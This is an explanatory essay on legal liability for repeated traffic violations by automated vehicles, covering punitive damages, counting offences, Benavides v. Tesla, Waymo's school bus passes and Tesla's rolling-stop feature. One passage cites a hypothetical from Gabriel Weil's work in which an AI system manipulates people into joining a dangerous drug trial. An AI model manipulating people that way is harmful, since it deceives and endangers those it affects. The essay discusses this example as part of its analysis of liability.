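- up to $500,000 for the pain and suffering of a permanent or long-term injury
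- up to $1 million to the heirs of someone who dies.

In return, victims would give up the right to sue the manufacturer, except for punitive damages. The girl's family would be paid quickly without having to prove that the pass was illegal. But the wage limit could leave a child with a lifelong disability badly short of money, as Abraham and Rabin partly acknowledge. The company would also pay the same for a lawful crash as for an unlawful one, so the fund would put a price on injuries but add nothing for repeated violations.

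Congress would have to create the system, which would start only when a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated. That is more than 70 million vehicles, while Waymo's school bus recall covered 3,067. Abraham and Rabin call the threshold a placeholder. A legislature could reasonably start earlier with robotaxis, whose operators already control every car.

### Suing over the same policy again

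A finding that the software was defective applies to every car that ran it, while a finding that one car drove negligently has little bearing on the next crash. The court would normally award only damages, not order the company to change the policy, but every later victim could also argue that the software was defective.

Issue preclusion may even save later victims from having to prove the same issue again. Under this rule, a company that has lost an issue after a full and fair trial may have to accept the finding in a later case. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let new plaintiffs use the rule in federal court, but told judges to refuse when the result would be unfair. It gave the example of a railroad that wins the first 25 lawsuits over a collision and loses the 26th, after which the remaining passengers should not win automatically. The company cannot use its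 own victories against new plaintiffs, because they have not yet had their day in court.

The rule varies by state. Texas courts let a new plaintiff rely on an earlier finding, but Georgia and Florida generally require both sides to have taken part in the first case. A family in Atlanta might therefore have to prove a defect that a jury in Austin had already found. The issue also has to be the same in both cases, so a verdict on Waymo's August release would not settle a case about later software or about the remote agent's mistake in January. A company can also avoid a binding finding by settling the first strong case.

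Supporters of the computer driver face a trade-off. A negligence claim costs a single victim less, but a design claim produces a finding that others may be able to use. If the same flaw injures fifty people, lawyers can spread the cost of the experts across all their claims.

Earlier incidents can help a plaintiff even if nobody sued over them, because they show what the company knew. If the car had hit the girl on 25 September 2025, Waymo's monitoring would have detected the first event three days earlier. By 1 December the company knew far more, though it could again cite its November update. Courts usually require earlier incidents to be substantially similar. Shared software makes that easier to show, but some of the Austin passes may have had other causes.

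### Punitive damages for repeated conduct

This knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which are added to the plaintiff's compensation to punish the defendant. Carelessness alone does not justify them. In Texas, the jurors would have to agree unanimously that the company acted with fraud, malice or gross negligence. Gross negligence means roughly that the company knew about an extreme risk and went ahead anyway.

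The Supreme Court has limited how far a jury can punish a company for doing the same thing to many people. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had sold an Alabama doctor a car as new even though it had been repainted, and the repainting reduced its value by about $4,000. BMW had sold about a thousand such cars across the country, and the jury apparently multiplied the two numbers to award $4 million in punitive damages. Alabama's highest court halved the award because most of the sales had taken place in other states. The Supreme Court still found it grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio between punitive damages and the harm, and the official penalties for similar conduct.

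In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer refused to settle claims against one of its customers. The jury heard about 20 years of the company's practices nationwide, many of them unrelated to the customer's case. The Court held that a state may not punish a company for conduct unlike what harmed the plaintiff, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

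In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a lawyer for a smoker's widow had asked the jury to think about how many other Oregon smokers had died like her husband. The Supreme Court held that jurors may consider harm to others when they judge how reprehensible a company's conduct was, but may not punish the company directly for injuring people outside the case. Justice Stevens dissented and wrote that he saw no difference between the two.

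| Case | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages the Court reviewed | Ratio | Punitive damages in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMW v. Gore* | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | $50,000 |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | about $9 million |
| *Philip Morris v. Williams* | about $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | $79.5 million, which Oregon's highest court upheld on other grounds |

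A jury in Austin could therefore consider the earlier school bus passes when judging the company's behaviour, but it could not multiply the girl's damages by 25. The passes would be stronger evidence than State Farm's other practices were, at least if the same software had broken the same law in the same way.

The comparison with official penalties makes it harder for lawsuits to make up for cheap tickets. In *Gore* the Court noted that Alabama's maximum fine for comparable conduct was $2,000. An operator could argue that a $300 ticket shows how lightly the authorities treat passing a school bus. The family could answer that a human driver who repeats the offence may lose their licence.

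State caps may matter more than the Constitution. Texas ordinarily limits punitive damages to twice the economic loss plus up to $750,000 of the noneconomic damages, or to $200,000 if that is more. If the girl had $50,000 in medical bills and received $200,000 for pain, a jury could add at most $300,000 in punitive damages, however many buses the fleet had passed.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest test so far of these rules for driving software involves Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that a human has to supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.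 The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have kept drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. As its share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages, Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

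Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the Chamber and three other industry groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The groups warn that such verdicts will make manufacturers abandon useful safety technology. Smith had raised a similar concern, that unpredictable liability could delay safer cars or make them more expensive. Abraham and Rabin thought the likely profits would outweigh this.

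Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's own share of the compensation. The $200 million award is 4.7 times that share but only about 1.6 times the full $129 million in compensation, so whether it exceeds Florida's usual three-to-one cap could depend on which figure the court uses.

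Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement and that dozens of similar cases are pending. If the award stands, it may protect Tesla from punitive damages in some of those cases, because Florida generally bars a second punitive award for the same course of conduct unless a judge finds that the first was totally insufficient.

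A robotaxi has no driver to bear two-thirds of the blame, so if a robotaxi had caused the same crash with nobody else at fault, its operator would have owed all $129 million, plus any punitive damages.

### Violations that injure nobody

The main weakness of civil claims is that most repeated violations, apparently including Waymo's school bus passes, injure nobody. Some states let people sue for severe distress after a near miss, but the rules are strict, and a parent who only saw the near miss on video would have no claim. A driver stuck behind a badly parked robotaxi loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Ordinary negligence law requires proof of injury, but a legislature could let people claim a fixed sum for each violation without it.

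Supporters can reply that a company that understood its expected liability would fix the software before anyone got hurt. Suppose, for illustration, that one illegal pass in 10,000 kills or badly injures a child, and that the average award is $20 million. Each pass then has an expected cost of $2,000, nearly seven times Waymo's $300 ticket in Austin.

The reply is sound in principle, but it requires the company to estimate a small risk well and care about damages it may not pay for years. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a fleet would have replaced its software many times by then. Forced arbitration also keeps some victims from suing in public court, and Koopman warned Congress that it reduces what a company expects to pay for each injury. An arbitration clause might stop a passenger from suing, but not the girl in Austin, who never agreed to a robotaxi's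 terms of service.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, is mainly concerned with harms so large that no company could pay for them and no insurer would cover them. A company has little reason to fear a judgment it could never pay, so Weil would allow punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller injury in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue, and the company pays for both their injuries and the much larger risk it took.

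This argument works better for a failure that affects many cars at once. It does not fit an ordinary school bus crash, because Alphabet could pay for one. Koopman and Widen warn that a bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could reverse it, and a start-up might go bankrupt after the first few. If such an update injured only one person before someone caught it, Weil's rule would let the damages in that person's lawsuit reflect the crashes that nearly happened.

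Weil's "near miss" still requires a victim with a claim, so the rule would not cover a car that passes a bus without touching anyone. The proposal also has a constitutional problem, because *Philip Morris* lets courts weigh the harm a company might have caused the plaintiff but not punish it for harm to people outside the case. Most of the people at risk in a catastrophe would be outside the case. Weil also concedes, in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to come with any warning.

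Weil's proposal for compulsory liability insurance may do more to address violations that cause no harm. An insurer that expected to pay for a future crash could raise an operator's premium as soon as its cars began illegally passing school buses. The insurer would need the incident data that outsiders now lack, and enough money at stake to justify studying it. California requires operators to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, which is less than 4 per cent of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*.

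## How many offences does one deployment commit?

The five views differ first on how many offences to count when one update leads a fleet to break the same law many times. The size of a fine, the length of a record and the number of criminal charges depend on the answer.

The unit of prosecution is whatever a statute treats as one offence. It can be an act, a victim, a vehicle, a day or a whole course of conduct. Legislatures choose the unit but often don't state it clearly, so courts have to work out what they meant.

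### How courts find the unit

In the 1880s, prosecutors in Utah charged Lorenzo Snow, a Mormon leader, with living with more than one woman. They brought one charge for each of three years, and he received three prison sentences. In *In re Snow* (1887), the Supreme Court held that he had committed a single continuous offence. The Court reasoned that if prosecutors could divide the offence by year, they could also divide it by week or day.

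In *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), a dealer had sold morphine to the same buyer on consecutive days and argued that the sales were one continuing offence. The Court counted two offences, because Congress had banned each sale rather than the business of selling. Judges therefore start by asking whether the legislature banned individual acts or the course of conduct they add up to.

Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubt about the wording of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In *Bell v. United States* (1955), a man had driven two women across a state line for prostitution on a single trip. Congress had not made clear whether to count women or trips, so the Court counted one offence. Three years later, it applied the same reasoning to a single shotgun blast that wounded two federal officers.

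The closest precedent for a software release is probably *United States v. Universal C.I.T. Credit Corp.* (1952). Prosecutors had charged a company with 32 violations of federal wage and record-keeping rules. The Court held that all the underpayments resulting from one managerial decision were one offence, however many employees and weeks the decision affected. A robotaxi operator could argue by analogy that releasing an update was one managerial decision, so the resulting violations by thousands of cars were one offence.

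That argument probably fails for school buses in Texas. Section 545.066 forbids a driver to pass a stopped bus, so each pass is a complete offence, much like each sale of morphine. Lenity doesn't help a defendant when the wording is clear. The operator would have a better case against a charge of recklessly endangering people, or under some future law that made releasing unsafe software the offence.

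The count also limits how often the state can prosecute, because the Constitution forbids a second prosecution for the same offence. If Texas counted each deployment as one offence, an operator could plead guilty to one pass in Austin, pay the fine and block charges for the other 24 passes. Georgia could still prosecute passes in Atlanta, since each state enforces its own laws.

### Letters, calls, scans and cars

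Companies that contact or process people automatically have already faced this question under civil statutes. In the 1970s Reader's Digest mailed nearly 18 million imitation cheques and bonds as advertising, despite an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission not to do so. It argued that each bulk mailing was one violation. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), a federal appeals court counted each letter as a violation, because penalties for a handful of mailings would have been too small to deter anyone. At up to $10,000 a letter, the maximum penalty was about $179 billion. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's penalty of $1.75 million, roughly 10 cents a letter.

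Judges have less discretion under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which entitles anyone who receives an illegal robocall to at least $500 for each one. *Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc* (Tallman, 2022), a federal appeals ruling from the Ninth Circuit, concerned a seller of weight-loss products that made recorded calls to try to win back former customers. Its system could place tens of thousands of calls "with the push of a button". A jury found that 1,850,440 calls were illegal, which at $500 each led to an award of $925,220,000.

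The Illinois legislature changed the unit for counting violations after seeing what the old one cost. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get consent before it collects a fingerprint or face scan, and sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The hamburger chain White Castle had its staff scan their fingers repeatedly at work. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the majority held that an employee has a separate claim for every scan and every transmission of a scan to another company. White Castle estimated that claims from up to 9,500 current and former employees could cost it more than $17 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Separate Claim for Each Unlawful Transmission of Biometric Info* (2023). The majority replied that damages under the Act were discretionary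 and that the legislature should deal with any excess.

The legislature did so in August 2024, allowing each person at most one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. Companies and plaintiffs then disputed whether the change covered lawsuits already under way. In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ruled that it did, in an opinion by Chief Judge Brennan (2026). The court reasoned that legislators had changed only the remedy, not the privacy duties. Reginald Clay alleged that Union Pacific, a railway, had made him scan his fingerprints about 1,500 times to enter its facilities. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* puts his potential damages under the old count at $7.5 million. Under the new one, the same claim is worth no more than $5,000. Illinois courts can still disagree with the ruling because it interprets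 a state law. None of the state's appellate courts had addressed the question when the law firm Thompson Coburn published *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

Counting violations per person instead of per scan still produces a large total when one program runs on millions of devices. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports potential damages of up to $32.5 billion, which equals $5,000 each for 6.5 million people.

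Under the Clean Air Act, each vehicle counts as a separate violation. In the Volkswagen emissions case, the government could seek up to $37,500 for most of the roughly 590,000 cars, a total of around $20 billion. The company settled the environmental and customs penalty claims for $1.45 billion in 2017, about $2,500 a car. Prosecutors charged the same scheme as three crimes, so the number of violations differed almost 200,000-fold depending on which statute the government used.

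| Case | What the law counted | Highest total on that count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's Digest | Each letter | About $179 billion | $1.75 million |
| ViSalus | Each call | $925 million as a minimum | Appeals court ordered a review of the total |
| White Castle | Each scan | More than $17 billion, by its own estimate | Settlement of about $9.4 million |
| Volkswagen | Each car | Around $20 billion | $1.45 billion |

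In three of these cases, the number of violations set only the maximum amount, and a judge or the negotiators then chose a far lower one. How violations are counted matters much more when the legislature has fixed the amount for each one, as Congress did for robocalls.

Courts sometimes choose the smaller count, even in civil cases. Alexandru Bittner had failed to file five annual reports, which should have covered 272 foreign bank accounts in total. The government wanted $10,000 for each account, or $2.72 million. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to count reports rather than accounts, which reduced the penalty to $50,000.

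### The cap on a related series

Congress has set a formula for penalizing vehicle-safety violations that share a cause. A company that breaks the main federal safety and recall duties faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation, and each vehicle and each failure to perform a required act counts as a separate violation. The total for "a related series of violations" cannot exceed $139,356,994. These amounts took effect on 30 December 2024 under the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024). *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*, in the online federal rulebook (eCFR), still listed them in August 2026.

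The penalty applies to breaches of a manufacturer's duties, such as selling a car that doesn't meet a safety standard or failing to repair a known defect. Driving past a school bus is not one of them, so 25 passes would cost an operator nothing under this rule. But if a late recall report counts once for each affected car, a company in Waymo's position, with 3,067 recalled vehicles, would face a maximum penalty of about $85 million.

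A company reaches the cap at about 5,000 vehicles, and further vehicles add nothing to the penalty. The cap hardly matters for today's robotaxi fleets but has mattered a lot for carmakers. In 2014 General Motors paid $35 million over its ignition switches, which was the cap at the time and came to about $13 for each of the 2.6 million cars recalled. Congress has raised both the penalty per violation and the cap. Until 2000 they were $1,000 a violation and $800,000 a series, according to the legislative notes that CustomsMobile reproduces, so a manufacturer then reached the cap at 800 vehicles.

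A company that withholds records or information from NHTSA pays by the day instead, at the rate of $27,874 that the agency mentioned when it demanded Waymo's records in December 2025. The cap is the same, but a company that ignored a single demand would take almost 14 years to reach it.

Neither penalty rule defines a "related series", although more than $100 million can depend on the definition. Honda's two maximum penalties in 2015 suggest that one company can have several series. It paid $35 million for failing to report deaths and injuries and another $35 million for failing to report warranty claims. If a legislature used the same formula for traffic violations, the school bus passes that resulted from Waymo's August release would probably form one series, and the pass that followed a remote agent's wrong answer would arguably belong to another. The operator would argue that its violations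 were all related and the regulator would argue otherwise, so someone would have to investigate the cause of each one. One of the main attractions of tickets is that they don't require this investigation.

### One update and 25 passes

Suppose the penalty is $500 per offence, and one update goes to 3,000 cars, which then make 25 illegal passes in total. The fine would be $500 if the update counts as one offence, $12,500 if each illegal pass counts, and $1.5 million if each updated car counts.

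| Unit | Number of violations | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1 | $500 |
| Illegal pass | 25 | $12,500 |
| Vehicle running the update | 3,000 | $1.5 million |

Supporters of repair are most sympathetic to counting by deployment, because they see one flaw that needs one correction. But counting this way works badly as a basis for fines. The first pass costs $500 and the next 24 are free, so the operator saves nothing by preventing them. The company also controls the number of deployments and could combine several risky changes in one release. When it installs an update in stages, as Waymo did in November 2025, the number of deployments is unclear. A regulator who wants repairs would do better to set a deadline and fine the company for missing it.

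Those who want to ticket every violation count each pass as an offence. Traffic law already does this, and the total rises with the number of times the cars put children in danger. The total also depends on how many passes someone records, so an operator would pay more in a district like Austin, which has cameras on every bus, than in one that has none. Supporters of the single-driver approach would enter the same 25 passes on one record and compare them with the distance the fleet had driven. The $12,500 matters little to them because the record could lead to a restriction that costs the operator far more.

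A penalty of $1.5 million is more likely to get a large company's attention. But at least 2,975 of the 3,000 cars never illegally passed a bus, and the operator would owe the same amount for 2,500 passes as for 25. Counting vehicles makes sense when the offence is putting an unlawful car on the road, as with Volkswagen's diesels, which all contained the cheating software when the company sold them. For a fleet, the vehicle count best fits an operator that knowingly leaves a dangerous flaw in all its cars.

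Supporters of criminal liability would prosecute in that same situation, but prosecutors would not necessarily charge one offence per car. They could charge one for each decision by managers to keep the fleet running, following the reasoning in *Universal C.I.T.* If people died, they could charge one per victim, as they did when PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a single fire. Civil claims also normally depend on someone being injured, and nobody is injured in this example, so the operator would owe nothing.

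A legislature could combine the better features of these counts by charging for each pass, capping the total for passes with one cause, and lifting the cap for any that happen after the repair deadline. This would partly protect the operator when its software repeats an honest mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, but not when the operator delays the repair.

### Constitutional limits on the total

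Even if a legislature sets no cap, the Constitution may limit the total. The Excessive Fines Clause of the Eighth Amendment applies to penalties paid to the government. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court held that forfeiting the full amount would be "grossly disproportional" to a reporting offence. In 2019 the Court confirmed that the clause also binds states, and therefore cities that issue traffic fines.

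The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does, in a case about a motel company that owed $841,200 in daily fines for going without workers' compensation insurance. But the court told the lower court to decide whether each day's fine was excessive, rather than the total. Under that approach, an operator with 25 fines of $500 would have to show that $500 was excessive for passing one school bus, which would be nearly impossible.

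The clause does not cover damages that one private party pays another, so companies facing mass claims rely on due process instead. In the leading case, an Arkansas railway overcharged two sisters 66 cents each, and each won $75. The Supreme Court upheld the awards in 1919, holding that damages set by statute violate due process only if they are "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable".

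In *ViSalus*, the Ninth Circuit held that this test can apply to the total award even when the amount for each violation is lawful. It told trial judges to consider, among other things, the award to each plaintiff, the total award, how persistent and how technical the violations were, and how much the company was to blame. It warned that a total would fail the test "only very rarely", since Congress could have capped the damages and chose not to. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the decision did not require the $925 million to be reduced.

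The trial judge then postponed the constitutional question. In February 2024 he ordered the parties to notify the people who had received the calls and process their claims first. If no more than 15 per cent of the money was claimed, he thought a constitutional problem unlikely, and he might return some or all of the rest to ViSalus. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, complains that the judge never explained why 15 per cent, or about $139 million, would be acceptable. Klotz, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies, wants courts to decide early so that defendants know what they face. The delay makes practical sense because an award that few people collect costs the company much less than the full amount. But it also makes the penalty depend on how many people file claims, which is unrelated to how badly the company behaved.

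Other judges have reduced awards without finding a reliable method. In 2019 the Eighth Circuit approved a cut from $500 to $10 for each of about 3.2 million robocalls, which reduced the total from $1.6 billion to about $32 million (Jones Day, 2019). In *Montera v. Premier Nutrition Corporation* (N.D. Cal., March 2025), a jury had found that a company falsely advertised a drink called Joint Juice as good for the joints. At $500 for each of the 166,249 units sold in New York, buyers would have received $83 million for products that cost them about $1.4 million. The judge found little guidance on how far to reduce an unconstitutional award. He chose $50 a unit, or $8.3 million, because a companion statute used that figure. This is more principled than picking a round number, but it works only when the legislature has set a second figure in a related statute.

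A school bus case would come nowhere near these limits, even at $1.5 million, but a common and minor violation might. If each of 3,000 cars rolled through ten stop signs a day, a $500 ticket for each violation would cost the operator $15 million a day, and a court would have very little law to guide it in judging the total. A legislature can prevent this by capping the total in the statute. Under the federal law on abusive debt collection, for example, statutory damages for a whole class of plaintiffs cannot exceed $500,000 or 1 per cent of the collector's net worth, whichever is less.

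## Does repeated software behaviour show intent?

Criminal law punishes deliberate harm far more severely than accidents, so the seriousness of 25 violations depends on what people at the company wanted, knew or overlooked. When one person repeats an act, the repetition can be evidence of intent. In 1915 an English court tried George Joseph Smith for drowning his wife in a bath, and let the jury hear that two later wives had died the same way, which made all three deaths very hard to explain as accidents.

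Repetition alone does not show intent in software, because a programming error repeats as reliably as a deliberate feature. Twenty-five similar passes of a school bus suggest a common cause, but they don't show that anyone intended them. Repetition is better evidence of knowledge, because each violation the company learns of makes it harder for managers to say they were unaware of the problem.

Mental state doesn't matter for most tickets, which are for strict-liability offences, but it does for more serious charges. In Texas, a person who recklessly puts someone else in imminent danger of serious injury commits a misdemeanour called deadly conduct. Software has no mental state in law, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone who built or ran it had the required mental state, and then attribute that mental state to the company.

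### The four mental states

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code defines four mental states. For a crime that involves causing a result, such as an injury, they are roughly:

- **Purpose:** the person's conscious object is to cause the result.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
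- **Negligence:** the person is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so criminal negligence is harder to prove than civil negligence. In the Code, "intentionally" means "purposely", according to the extracts in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*.

LawShelf, which publishes introductory law courses, distinguishes purpose from knowledge with the example of a woman who bombs an aeroplane to kill two of the hundred people on board. She kills those two purposely and the other 98 knowingly, because she knows the others will die but does not want them to.

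A person can have different mental states about different parts of the same event. An engineer may want a car to roll through a stop sign and hope that it never hits anyone. That engineer intends the violation but is at most reckless or negligent about a crash.

### Is code written in advance premeditated?

A human driver takes a second or two to decide to pass a school bus, while the people who write driving software make their decisions weeks earlier and have time to test the results. That extra time does not necessarily make every violation by a fleet premeditated.

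Premeditation means thinking about an act beforehand and deciding to go ahead with it. It matters mainly in homicide law, where many American states use it to separate first-degree murder from lesser killings. Courts disagree about how much thought it requires, and some accept a few moments of it. The Model Penal Code does not use premeditation to grade murder, and neither Texas nor Georgia requires it for a murder conviction. Premeditation has no role in an ordinary traffic case, although a judge may punish a planned offence more heavily.

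Writing code in advance does not show that its effects were intended, because programmers write their mistakes in advance too. Waymo's engineers planned the August release, but nothing in the public record suggests that they planned for cars to drive past stopped school buses. The extra time does support a higher standard of care, because a company with weeks to test a decision has less excuse for missing an obvious danger than a driver with two seconds to react.

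### Four routes to the same violation

Two cars can roll through the same stop sign at the same speed for very different reasons, and someone watching a video of them could not tell why either car did it.

| How the violation came about | Mental state it most readily supports |
|---|---|
| Someone wrote it into the software on purpose | Purpose, as to the violation |
| The company knew the error rate and accepted it at release | Recklessness if the risk was unjustifiable; knowledge is disputed |
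| The policy learned it from data, and nobody chose it | Negligence, if reasonable testing would have caught it |
| The company learned of it and left it running | Recklessness, and possibly knowledge if it was practically certain to recur |

Learned behaviour is the hardest to attribute to anyone. A policy trained on recordings of human drivers may roll through stop signs because many people do. Engineers chose the recordings without choosing that behaviour. If they knew the recordings were full of rolling stops and used them without checking the effect, a charge of recklessness is reasonable. Releasing the software after their own tests reveal the behaviour means accepting a known error.

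### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's rolling-stop feature is the clearest public example of a violation that a company designed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) covers 53,822 cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software. An update on 20 October 2020 introduced the feature, which let a car roll through an all-way stop without stopping completely. The driver had to have enabled it in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching at less than 5.6 miles an hour. Every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less, visibility had to be good, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

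A list of conditions like that has to be written deliberately, so it is strong evidence both that people at Tesla wanted the cars to roll through stop signs and that they wanted to avoid hitting anyone. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to the feature.

Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law aims to prevent. Tesla could argue that a rolling stop at an empty junction harms nobody. A prosecutor could reply that drivers must stop partly because they sometimes fail to see people, and that a car would roll through if it failed to detect a cyclist. No court appears to have heard either argument, since a stop-sign ticket doesn't require proof of purpose.

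Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the feature, 15 months after releasing it. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla called the feature a "defect", a term that covers both deliberate designs and mistakes under the recall statute.

A year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test software. Fortune (2023) reported that the software could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely and fail to follow speed limits. A failure to stop in 2023 may have looked much like a rolling stop in 2021, but Tesla had removed the rolling-stop feature by then. Proving purpose would therefore have required evidence of a new design decision.

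### The school bus passes after notice

People at Waymo could be blamed for different things as the autumn of 2025 went on. For the early period, the public record supports negligence at most, because nobody appears to have chosen the behaviour.

A charge of recklessness would probably be strongest for the period from 30 October, when a committee approved an early fix, to 17 November, when the last cars received it. During those 18 days Waymo understood the fault and kept the affected cars in service. At the district's average of 1.5 passes a week, about four more would have been expected in Austin alone, with roughly a 98 per cent chance of at least one. This estimate does not account for cars that had already received the update, and Waymo may not have known the district's figure until 20 November. But managers did not need an exact rate to see that more passes were likely.

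Waymo could argue that a company rushing out a repair is not disregarding the risk. This defence is substantial but incomplete, because the company could also have kept the cars away from school buses until the repair was finished.

Waymo's belief after 17 November that it had solved the problem is a defence to recklessness. A person who honestly believes that a danger has passed is not consciously disregarding it, though they may be negligent in believing so. But by mid-January 2026 Waymo knew that its cars were still passing buses. Even if it did not know why, its managers could be aware of the risk without understanding the fault.

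The cause of each later pass still matters. If the remote agent's wrong answer on 12 January was an honest mistake, the agent was negligent at most. The company would be reckless only if someone responsible knew that agents gave wrong answers often enough to be dangerous and did too little about it. The risk must also be substantial, and a handful of passes among thousands of encounters a week might not pose such a risk. NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it identified came after the remedy matters because Waymo had notice by then. The statement does not show what managers knew about each incident or what else they tried.

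### Speed profiles and the 2025 investigation

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that about 2.88 million vehicles have had the software. By then, the agency had found 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most involved cars driving through red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. In December it counted 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports.

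Nine days after the investigation opened, Tesla owners began receiving an update with a new speed profile called "Mad Max". According to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025), the profile offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", another profile. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that Tesla tested a mode of that name in 2018 and dropped it after a public outcry.

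Some drivers said that cars using the new profile exceeded the speed limit, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information (Carrier Management, 2025). The release note is weaker evidence of purpose than the rolling-stop conditions, because a profile can be faster than "Hurry" and still obey the limit, for instance by accelerating harder or overtaking more. Design documents that set a target speed above the posted limit would be much stronger evidence.

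NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December, asks Tesla for its tests and internal assessments of the violations, the related software changes, and the miles that cars had driven with the software on. It does not mention the speed profiles. Tesla's answers could show whether it knew, when it released each version, how often its software broke the law.

Tesla needed several extensions to answer NHTSA's information request. In January 2026 it said that a keyword search had returned many irrelevant items, leaving 8,313 records for staff to read at about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). So a company can hold evidence of a pattern before anyone there recognises it. The latest public filing appears to be NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 20 March, which gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its answers about individual crashes. NHTSA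 does not appear to have announced a conclusion since.

### When a human is supervising

Full Self-Driving differs from a robotaxi's software because a person has to watch the road and intervene. NHTSA holds that this driver remains "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law. That makes it easy to decide who gets a ticket, but it can hide how the software's designers contributed to the violation.

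A driver who selects a fast profile and watches the car exceed the limit knows about the speeding and allows it. People at Tesla may share the blame if they designed the profile to speed. But under the Model Penal Code, someone who helps another person commit an offence is generally guilty as an accomplice only if they meant to promote or facilitate it. Tesla could say that it expected drivers to use the profile lawfully.

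Some drivers complained that the software gave no warning before it ran a red light or entered the wrong lane, so NHTSA is examining whether such manoeuvres leave an attentive driver enough time to respond. A driver who had no time may still get the ticket but has done little to deserve blame. The manufacturer can argue that it reasonably relied on drivers to catch mistakes, unless its own data showed that drivers often reacted too late.

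Sometimes the driver causes the dangerous behaviour. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in which a Model 3 hit a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding the driver-assistance system. A count of fatal crashes "involving" the software would include this crash, although it provides little evidence of what the software would have done by itself.

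Tesla's robotaxis remove most of this difficulty. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they speed in active school zones while the automated driving system is on. The evidence is still thin. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports three social media videos and four incidents in NHTSA's count, with no crashes. NHTSA estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and has until around 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation.

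### Knowing that some trip will go wrong

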